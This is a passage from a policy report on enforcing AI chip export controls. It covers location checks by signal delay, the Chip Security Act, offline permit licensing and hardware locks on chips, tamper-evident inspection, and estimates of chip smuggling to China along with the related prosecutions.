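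A slow reply is harder to interpret than a fast one. If congestion makes the chip in Kuala Lumpur take 30 milliseconds to answer the landmark in Singapore, the reply time no longer rules out Hong Kong. If no answer comes, the chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) therefore expects these checks to produce leads that investigators would follow up with physical inspections. CSET's researchers compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and preferred timed messages, or pings, to video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail chips in. Pings also become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. The researchers concluded that the system would strengthen enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost",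 but that its weaknesses had received too little attention.

Location checks also depend on somebody knowing where each chip should be, so in practice they would require at least a partial register. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for this information, since a chip may change hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party.

Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using a chip. A chip in Kuala Lumpur reports the same location whether a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese developer has rented it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location is only meaningful in context. To detect the rentals that BIS restricted in November 2026, officials would still need the data centre's customer records.

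#### Demonstrations and Nvidia's software

The Heritage Foundation, which supports location checks, reports that developers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s. That is good evidence that the timing works on real hardware, but it doesn't show whether a well-funded attacker could extract the key.

Nvidia already uses signal delay to monitor some of its customers' chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it would require "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the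 tool if they are outside the United States.

The tool estimates location from signal delay and server data, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). If all 100,000 were B200s, they would equal about 230,000 H100s, or 1.4 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The new requirement will increase that share. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026).

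Nvidia would be checking on its own customers, and it would lose sales if it found that they had broken the rules. To avoid this conflict of interest, CSET suggests having a third party, certified by BIS, run the landmark servers.

Another design, described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, has neighbouring machines regularly confirm one another's presence. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection, though the owner would not have to disclose where the group is. US authorities have also put physical trackers inside server shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). A tracker can help build a case against a particular smuggler, but officials must already suspect the shipment, and the tracker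 stops being useful once someone finds it.

### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the original bill would have required chips under export control entries 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These could include regular check-ins with a server to verify the chips' location. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

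The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It gave the Commerce Secretary a year to require mechanisms that could reliably show whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". The 2025 bill set shorter deadlines, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

Republican Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed for the House defence bill in June 2026, begins with a study. The Secretary would have 210 days to assess the possible mechanisms and their costs and recommend a set of them to Congress. Draft regulations would follow within 270 days of the Act becoming law and final ones within a year. The Secretary would still have to require mechanisms, but only "to the extent consistent with" those recommendations, so a Secretary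 who recommended little would not have to require much.

Huizenga's amendment lists on-site audits, pings from a landmark server and signed statements from trusted companies as acceptable mechanisms, and the Secretary may add others. The requirements could differ by region and company. An American cloud company might only have to certify that its chips in Malaysia are all accounted for, while a local competitor might have to accept pings. Audits would suit data centres with no internet connection, as the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out in *The Chip Security Act*.

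Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, while nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The word "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, but it doesn't require them.

The June amendment would also allow the Secretary to keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current user of each, and to demand the necessary information from anyone involved in making, selling or guarding them. The record would not cover chips in the United States, so it would be of little use for a domestic training permit. It would also leave out gaming cards and ordinary CPUs.

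The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had passed one (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Rehman wrote in November that negotiators were expected to release a final text in December. Senator Tim Scott's endorsement improved the chip bills' prospects but did not settle whether the Chip Security Act would begin with a mandate or a study.

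#### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Democratic Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's own staff told him privately that tracking is feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster wants the bill to pass, but his account is supported by the fact that Nvidia already requires some customers to use Fleet Intelligence. A system for 100,000 chips may still run into new problems with millions.

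In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET was less optimistic about the cost in 2026, and its preferred system includes inspections. Inspectors have to visit sites whose pings look suspicious, and each false alarm takes up a legitimate customer's time. The June amendment would give owners a reasonable period to repair a faulty mechanism before they had to report it.

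The privacy objection depends on what the software collects. A ping reveals a chip's identity and its maximum distance from a landmark, but not the data the chip is processing. Fleet Intelligence also monitors how well chips perform, which could reveal something about a customer's business. An operator could check locations without collecting performance data, so a law could require location checks and forbid collecting that data.

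Nvidia has also objected to any backdoor, kill switch or spyware in its chips. The CAIS Action Fund overstates the Act's protection when it replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. The clause it cites prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring a kill switch, and the June amendment has a similar clause, but neither prohibits the government from requiring one under another law. These clauses may not reassure foreign customers who distrust the US government, and a new mechanism could also give hackers a way in.

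If those customers switched to Chinese chips, the United States would lose both the sales and the ability to track the hardware. The June amendment would let the Secretary waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage and ordinary export controls could not solve the problem. It would also let the Secretary recommend relaxing export controls for chips that have the mechanisms, so that companies could sell them in more countries.

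## Can chips be built to enforce a licence themselves?

A location check can reveal that an AI chip has gone missing, but the chip still works for whoever has it. Under offline licensing, the chip would stop or slow down unless it held a current permit from a regulator, and it could check the permit without an internet connection. Researchers have published detailed designs, though the most secure ones have not been built.

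### How a permit works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a simple version, which a chipmaker could deliver by updating a chip's firmware, the basic software that runs the device. It has five steps:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number and asks for a permit.
2. If the regulator agrees, it writes a small file with the chip's number, a permit number and an allowance of work, and signs the file with a secret key.
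3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the permit is for this chip and has a higher number than any permit it has used before.
4. The chip records the permit as used, adds the allowance to a counter and starts work.
5. The counter runs down as the chip works. At zero the chip stops until it gets another permit.

The owner could request permits by email and carry them to the chip on a memory stick, so the system would also work in a data centre with no outside connection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a variant from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a permit drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that speed, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, instead of the normal 29 days.

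The chip has to record which permits it has used, or its owner could use the same one forever. Ordinary memory is too easy to rewrite, so Petrie suggests using tiny fuses that the chip can blow but not restore, and guesses that existing chips have tens or hundreds to spare. At one fuse per permit, monthly permits would use up 60 fuses in five years and daily permits 1,825. Alternatively, the chip could generate a new random number for each request, and the regulator would sign a permit valid only for that number. This saves memory but requires a two-way exchange for every permit.

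#### How much training a permit allows

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The sample permit in the proposal is for 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 about six days. A regulator could count operations instead. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a chip in full use for 30 days performs

10¹⁵ × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP,

so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need

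10²⁴ / (2.6 × 10²¹) ≈ 390

chip-months of permits. The choice of unit matters because clock cycles pass even while a chip is waiting for data. At 40 per cent utilisation the developer would still need 390 chip-months if the permits counted operations, but about 965 if they counted cycles.

Neither kind of permit shows what the chips are working on. If a regulator issues a month of permits for 1,000 H100s, their owner can use them for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP or for thousands of small experiments. To control training runs, the regulator would have to add up the permits held by each owner and any related companies, and ask about their plans. Offline licensing on its own is better suited to export control, where the government mainly wants to decide who may use the chips.

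### The pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes making offline licensing part of a "pause button" for AI. Governments would agree on a limit for training runs and enforce it with hardware locks, chip registers, customer checks, export controls and caps on chip production. Regulators could renew permits automatically in normal times and stop renewing them in an emergency.

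How quickly the pause took effect would depend on how long the permits lasted. Suppose a company has just loaded 30-day permits onto 100,000 H100s when the regulator stops issuing them. The chips could keep running for 30 days, just long enough to complete a training run at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in Executive Order 14110. With one-day permits, they could do only about a thirtieth as much computation. Owners could also delay the pause by saving up permits. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that before issuing more permits, the regulator require signed proof from each chip that it has used its earlier ones.

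Short permits also mean that any fault in the regulator's service would soon shut down lawful users. When setting the length of a permit, the regulator must therefore balance the ability to pause chips quickly against a reliable supply of computing power.

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that credible mechanisms for a pause already exist, though their own ratings are more cautious. They expect developers could get offline licensing working in firmware within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. They rate locks in purpose-built hardware as highly resistant, but expect these to need several years of research.

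### Three ways to build the lock

Ansari describes three designs for measuring a chip's work and enforcing a limit on it. The first spreads thousands of small locks across the chip. The second adds a separate processor to control the chip and seals both in an enclosure. The third, and cheapest, reuses counters that the chip already has.

#### Thousands of small locks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building up to 10,000 small circuits into each chip. Each circuit controls an essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and has its own usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control. The regulator's public key is wired into each circuit, so the chip contains no secret key for an attacker to extract.

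Petrie claims that the locks would take up less than 1 per cent of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole lock. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 locks would use

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

of them. The arithmetic is right, but it counts transistors rather than measuring the area of a finished design. Ansari considers the budget tight once engineers add protection against attackers who measure or disturb the circuit. If that made each lock four times as large, the total would be 2 per cent. The claim is therefore optimistic, though 2 per cent would hardly rule the design out.

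Issuing the permits could be a bigger problem, because each lock needs its own. Petrie assumes two permits per lock per day. For a million chips with 10,000 locks each, that is 20 billion permits a day, or about 230,000 a second. After a power cut, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need a billion permits before it could restart fully. A service built for the normal load would take more than an hour to issue them, even if it did nothing else.

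#### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world. This "guarantee processor" could monitor all the data and instructions going in and out. It could then sign a statement such as "this model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train" without revealing anything else about the model. It could also block work that broke rules set by the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of governments.

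Unlike a simple permit, this design could measure a whole training run. Each guarantee processor would attach a receipt to the results it passed on, recording how much computation had gone into them. Adding up the receipts, from the random numbers training began with to the finished model, would give the total computation used. A developer could not hide a large run by splitting it among many chips, provided they all had guarantee processors.

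In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think the most promising place for outside engineers to build the processor is the network card, which handles the data that chips in different servers exchange. They would like the processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, about 0.5 per cent of the chip's work. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much this arrangement would slow the chip.

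The enclosure has to keep attackers out while letting a great deal of heat escape. If someone opened it, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing its fuses. Banks and governments already use sealed processors to protect cryptographic keys, but Petrie and Aarne found only four products on sale with the highest American security certification. Researchers have defeated the security of an older IBM model.

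Petrie and colleagues keep this self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But they suggest that the processor should block the chip if it goes without a firmware update for too long, perhaps three months. Whoever signs the updates could therefore still disable the chip by withholding them. One safeguard would be a minimum speed that no later rule could take away, though a higher minimum would weaken the rules as well as giving owners more protection.

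#### Counters that already exist

The H100 already counts its operations, memory use, data transfers and power consumption, to help programmers find faults and improve performance. A regulator could require chipmakers to add a maximum value for these counters, set by a permit. This would be the cheapest option because the counters are already on the chip. Ansari judges it the easiest to defeat, because software can reach the counters and their designers didn't try to protect them from the chip's owner.

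Ansari recommends starting with these counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and developing guarantee processors for agreements between states that do not trust each other. This suits the likely opponents, because a company trying to avoid paperwork will mostly look for software flaws, while a state can take chips apart in a laboratory.

### How close the technology is

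Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, including many that don't involve changing the chip. Some get two ratings because a basic version is easier to build than a secure one.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records; physical inspections; cutting off cloud customers; export controls |
| Usable now in a basic form, near-term in a fuller one | Classifying workloads; monitoring electricity use; tracking chips through trade data and registers; controls on chipmaking equipment |
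| Usable now as a reporting duty, needs research if the hardware enforces it | Licensing of large training runs |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers |
| Near-term in a basic form, needs research for a secure one | Location tracking; remote checks of a chip's software and licence |
| Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | Limits on connections between chips |
| Needs research and development | On-chip metering; proof of what ran in a protected part of the chip; cryptographic proof of training; guarantee processors; hardware off-switches |
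| Needs research, speculative politically | Disabling chips remotely |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments have signed |

According to Ansari, the mechanisms that a treaty would need most are also the least mature. Of the six that the review places at the core of a treaty, four still need research: on-chip metering, proof of training, guarantee processors and off-switches. The other two, inspections and controls on the chip supply chain, can be at least partly used today. Countries could therefore begin verifying a treaty without locked chips, but inspectors would need more access to data centres, and data-centre owners would have less privacy.

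The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and secret projects may be further ahead. Even so, Ansari notes that Sastry and colleagues, who made the main case for governing computing hardware, called remote enforcement through chips "highly speculative" and "unproven".

#### How long it would take

In January 2024, Onni Aarne and two colleagues estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If companies started at the end of 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The approach relies on chipmaking staying concentrated, and Ansari estimates that this concentration could weaken by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view. If it weakens by 2032, mechanisms begun now would arrive too late.

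Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years for locks built into new chips, with one to four years for design and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. Adding hardware to existing chips, or changing only their firmware, might take two to four years if it proved easy. They estimate that a serious outside development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with the price of a large cluster.

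Petrie thought in 2024 that firmware licensing could be in use within twelve months, assuming chipmakers wanted to build it. Petrie's later hardware locks and the guarantee processor have not reached production either. In April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had manufactured the locks or the processor, or tested them against physical attacks.

#### What exists so far

Some of the components are further along. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an AI chip's power use in fine detail, which could help identify the kind of work the chip is doing. A start-up called TamperSec was developing sealed enclosures for AI hardware when jonathan h advertised jobs there on the forum LessWrong, but the advertisement is not evidence that the company had a working product.

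The biggest advance is in confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's work and lets the customer verify what software a chip is running. In early 2025, Nvidia's version did not work across several servers. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a rack of 72 AI chips. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 139 such racks, and a verifier would have to combine their records.

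Confidential computing does not stop a developer from running forbidden software on a chip outside the protected system. Nvidia also built it mainly to protect customers from thieves and from one another, whereas a regulator has to guard against the customers themselves. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers it unclear whether the technology's security assumptions are acceptable for regulatory use.

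### Two earlier hardware locks

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Privacy groups and technology companies opposed the scheme, few private customers bought telephones containing the chip, and by 1996 the scheme had effectively ended.

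Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining is closer to offline licensing. In February 2021 the company launched the RTX 3060, a gaming card designed to run at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ether. Nvidia wanted to keep miners from buying up cards meant for gamers. It said nobody could hack the limiter, but the next month it accidentally released a test version of its own software that removed the restriction. Nvidia introduced a new version of the limiter, but in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards.

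Petrie argues that offline licensing is probably simpler than the mining limiter, since the chip doesn't have to detect what kind of work it is doing. That would remove one weakness, but a regulator would still be exposed to the manufacturer's mistakes. Petrie warns that owners could keep using one faulty firmware release indefinitely if they refused later updates.

Nobody had to alter thousands of chips by hand to defeat Clipper or the limiter. Putting 10,000 locks on a chip makes physical attacks much harder, but it does not protect against a flaw that all the locks share. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on the same chip, including some that rely on different cryptography. This would help against a flaw in one design, but engineers would have more circuits to test.

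Businesses accept some locks on their chips. Intel sells server processors with features that customers can pay to activate later, which Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as a precedent. But Intel's customers choose to buy an extra feature, while an AI company would have to keep asking a government for permission to use a chip it had already paid for.

### The dispute over backdoors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, its chip for China. The regulator said that American politicians had called for tracking technology in exported chips, and that American experts had claimed Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied there was one. In August the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

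A few days after the summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and should never have them. He called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying this, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can turn off. The Chinese government's reaction suggests that this risk exists even when the chips have no such feature.

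The security objection is that anyone who takes over the licensing system also controls the chips. A thief with the regulator's secret key could issue unlimited permits. Someone who destroyed every copy of the key could permanently disable all chips that depend on it, including those in hospitals and banks. An attacker might also cut off the permit service during a war or a financial crisis.

A simple permit system poses less risk of spying, because the chip needs to send out only its identity number or a random number, and the owner can carry the permit in by hand. A regulator can also publish the design so that outsiders can look for hidden functions. A guarantee processor poses a greater risk because it can read the data passing through it, so customers would have to trust both its design and the factory that made it. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design and letting the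 parties inspect samples of the finished hardware.

Dividing the key among several regulators reduces the danger from a single thief or government. If a permit needed signatures from six of nine countries, a thief would have to steal six keys to forge one. But if four countries refused to sign or lost their keys, every chip would eventually stop. Requiring fewer signatures would make stoppages less likely but forgery easier.

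Ansari sees remote disabling as mainly a political problem. Most countries buy their AI chips from American companies, and few would want a foreign government to be able to switch off their data centres. A country that agreed to shared control would still need to trust that the United States had not kept a backdoor.

### Would evidence of tampering be enough?

The lock may not have to be unbreakable. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, can't switch off a reactor, but its seals and cameras show whether someone has interfered with nuclear material. Ansari argues that AI hardware should meet a similar standard, so that breaking a lock costs companies and criminal groups more than obeying the rules, and a state that attacks its own chips leaves traces for inspectors to find.

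As with a register of chips, inspectors could rely on a random sample. Suppose a government has secretly tampered with 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a declared data centre, and inspectors open 300 servers at random, each holding one chip. They have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one tampered chip if they always recognise tampering, and about a 78 per cent chance if they recognise it only half the time. An imperfect seal can therefore deter large-scale cheating, as long as inspectors choose the servers and the government cannot replace the seals before the inspection.

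This reply works for verification but not for every use of a lock. Petrie and Aarne explain that evidence of tampering is enough to check claims about past work. It can't guarantee what a chip will do in future, because the owner may decide that getting caught no longer matters. It doesn't help against smuggling either, since nobody will inspect a chip in a secret data centre. A lock can stop a smuggled chip from working only if it withstands tampering.

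The equipment is also less ready than the comparison with nuclear inspection suggests. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that the agency's purpose-built cameras are not commercially available. An ordinary security camera seemed suitable, but its documentation didn't confirm that it recorded the time and place in its files. Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt existing seals and cameras for AI data centres in two to ten person-years, though they add that some Cold War seals were reportedly broken.

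#### Checks from outside the chip

Some researchers would avoid relying on the AI chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records digital fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a cluster. Verifiers could later use the fingerprints to check the operator's account of its work. The device is still a concept, but its designers say all its components are proven or quick to build from commercial hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another system that operators could add to existing hardware. Guards and inspectors would have to check the wiring, but they wouldn't need to examine the inside of the chips.

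The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues combines on-chip mechanisms with cameras and inspectors, because they doubt that any one method would be enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four kill switches, and only three offline licensing in firmware. As a last resort at a monitored site, Koopmanschap and Barten would cut off electricity to the whole building, which requires no special chips.

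That last resort is unavailable when nobody knows where the chips are, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first with hidden chips. A built-in lock could stop those chips wherever they were, because their permits would run out, but only if it was installed before they disappeared. Honest owners might add a firmware lock to chips they already have, particularly if the government required it for buying more, but smugglers would not, so hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents already in China would keep working without a permit.

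## How well has chip licensing been enforced so far?

Smugglers have probably taken the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100 chips to China since the United States began licensing exports in October 2022. American prosecutors have brought charges over billions of dollars' worth of chips, but often long after the chips were gone, and the largest case has not gone to trial. The smuggled chips are a small share of the world's AI hardware but a large share of China's, so how bad this record looks depends partly on which total they are compared with.

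### Estimates of smuggling

In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that smuggling was still fairly small but would grow. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 20,000 to 800,000.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the estimate by multiplying the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, listings for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. This implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they do not have, and several may advertise the same ones.

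Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figure to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) added an estimate that combines two methods. The first starts outside China, with publicly alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, and adjusts the total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undiscovered cases. It gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second follows CNAS in multiplying the number of sellers in China, where selling the chips is legal, by sales per seller. It gave a median of 700,000.

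| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges overlap, but they confirm each other less than independent estimates would, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about how many sellers there were and how much they sold. Epoch AI's total is higher than Zakaria's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation.

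The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. If known cases add up to 100,000 chips, a detection rate of 80 per cent implies a true total of 125,000, while a rate of 10 per cent implies a million. Epoch AI allows for detection rates across that whole range and uses about 25 per cent as its middle value. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

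Two cases account for 89 per cent of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents publicly alleged to have been diverted. One is the prosecution of people associated with Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, which involves about 141,000. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and involves about 111,000. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

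Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it could also arise if customs officials in the two countries classified the same goods differently.

Individually documented sales give a far smaller number. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS considers these figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the records.

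### The share that leaked

Epoch AI's 2026 study equates nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents with a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic total at about 1.2 million. Using the median estimate for smuggling, the smuggled share of China's total is

660,000 / (660,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 35 per cent.

Contraband makes up an estimated 19 to 57 per cent of China's AI computing power.

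Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on Nvidia's H20, the main legal import, between its introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025. This bought them computing power equal to about 220,000 H100s. If the median estimate of smuggling is right, smugglers delivered three times as much.

Smuggling also increased after the rules tightened. The Financial Times found that sellers in China sold over $1 billion of banned chips in about three months after the government restricted the H20. One of them sold about $400 million worth. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, three times its estimate for 2024.

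The median estimate is roughly the capacity that a single American developer, xAI, had at the time. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to significantly narrow the gap with the largest American cloud companies.

### Prosecutions

The Department of Justice (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling. It also reported an eighteen-fold increase in financial penalties over the Biden administration. But that comparison covers every kind of export-control case, and the department did not publish the underlying amounts, so it shows little about how much chip smugglers have paid.

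In the biggest case, prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with Super Micro in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. Prosecutors say the scheme started around October 2023, well over two years before anyone was publicly charged. They allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and that buyers in China received most of the rest.

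Only one of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has admitted guilt. He pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager, remains in Taiwan and has not appeared in court.

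Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. An investigation led by its board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged smuggling scheme (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*).

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer, a small supplier near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice announced a three-count indictment in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes prosecutors' allegations that Lui and others sent GPU servers to China in 2023 and 2024, and that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. If the allegations are true, at least some of the chips could have been in use for nearly two years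 before the arrest.

Other cases are smaller. In March 2026 prosecutors charged two Americans and a Chinese national with plotting to send China $170 million of Nvidia hardware. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the quantity at 600 chips, but that would be over $280,000 per chip, so the figure may refer to servers. Another case involves a plea deal concerning a company called Hao Global. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s in that case as believed to have reached China. Quartz (2026) mentions alleged exports of $160 million of H100s and H200s in what appears to be the same case.

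| Case | Alleged scale | Outcome or latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro associates | $2.5 billion | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
| EarthMade Computer | Over $300 million | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Three defendants charged in March 2026 | $170 million | Charges announced |
| Hao Global | $160 million | Plea deal |

EconoTimes reviewed five American cases with 14 defendants and found guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence. In a Los Angeles case, the exporter's paperwork listed the destination as Malaysia or Singapore. Neither destination required a licence at the time, so the shipment would have looked lawful to customs officers. The November 2026 rule closes this gap by requiring licences for most such sales.

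Other governments have begun to act too. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and alleged that 74 of the servers had entered China.

Prosecutions deter best when they are quick and likely, and these have been neither. But arresting a repeat offender can also break up a supply route and reveal earlier sales. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may have reduced the flow of smuggled chips, but its estimate ends in 2025, before the Super Micro charges, so it can't show whether that happened.

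### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is the harder test of enforcement, because the authorities were suspicious early and the company was one of the region's largest buyers. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS. C4ADS found that the company had a complicated ownership structure with possible ties to China.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025, according to the Department of Justice, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. BIS officers and Singapore's police inspected Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation and had announced no charges by the start of December 2026.

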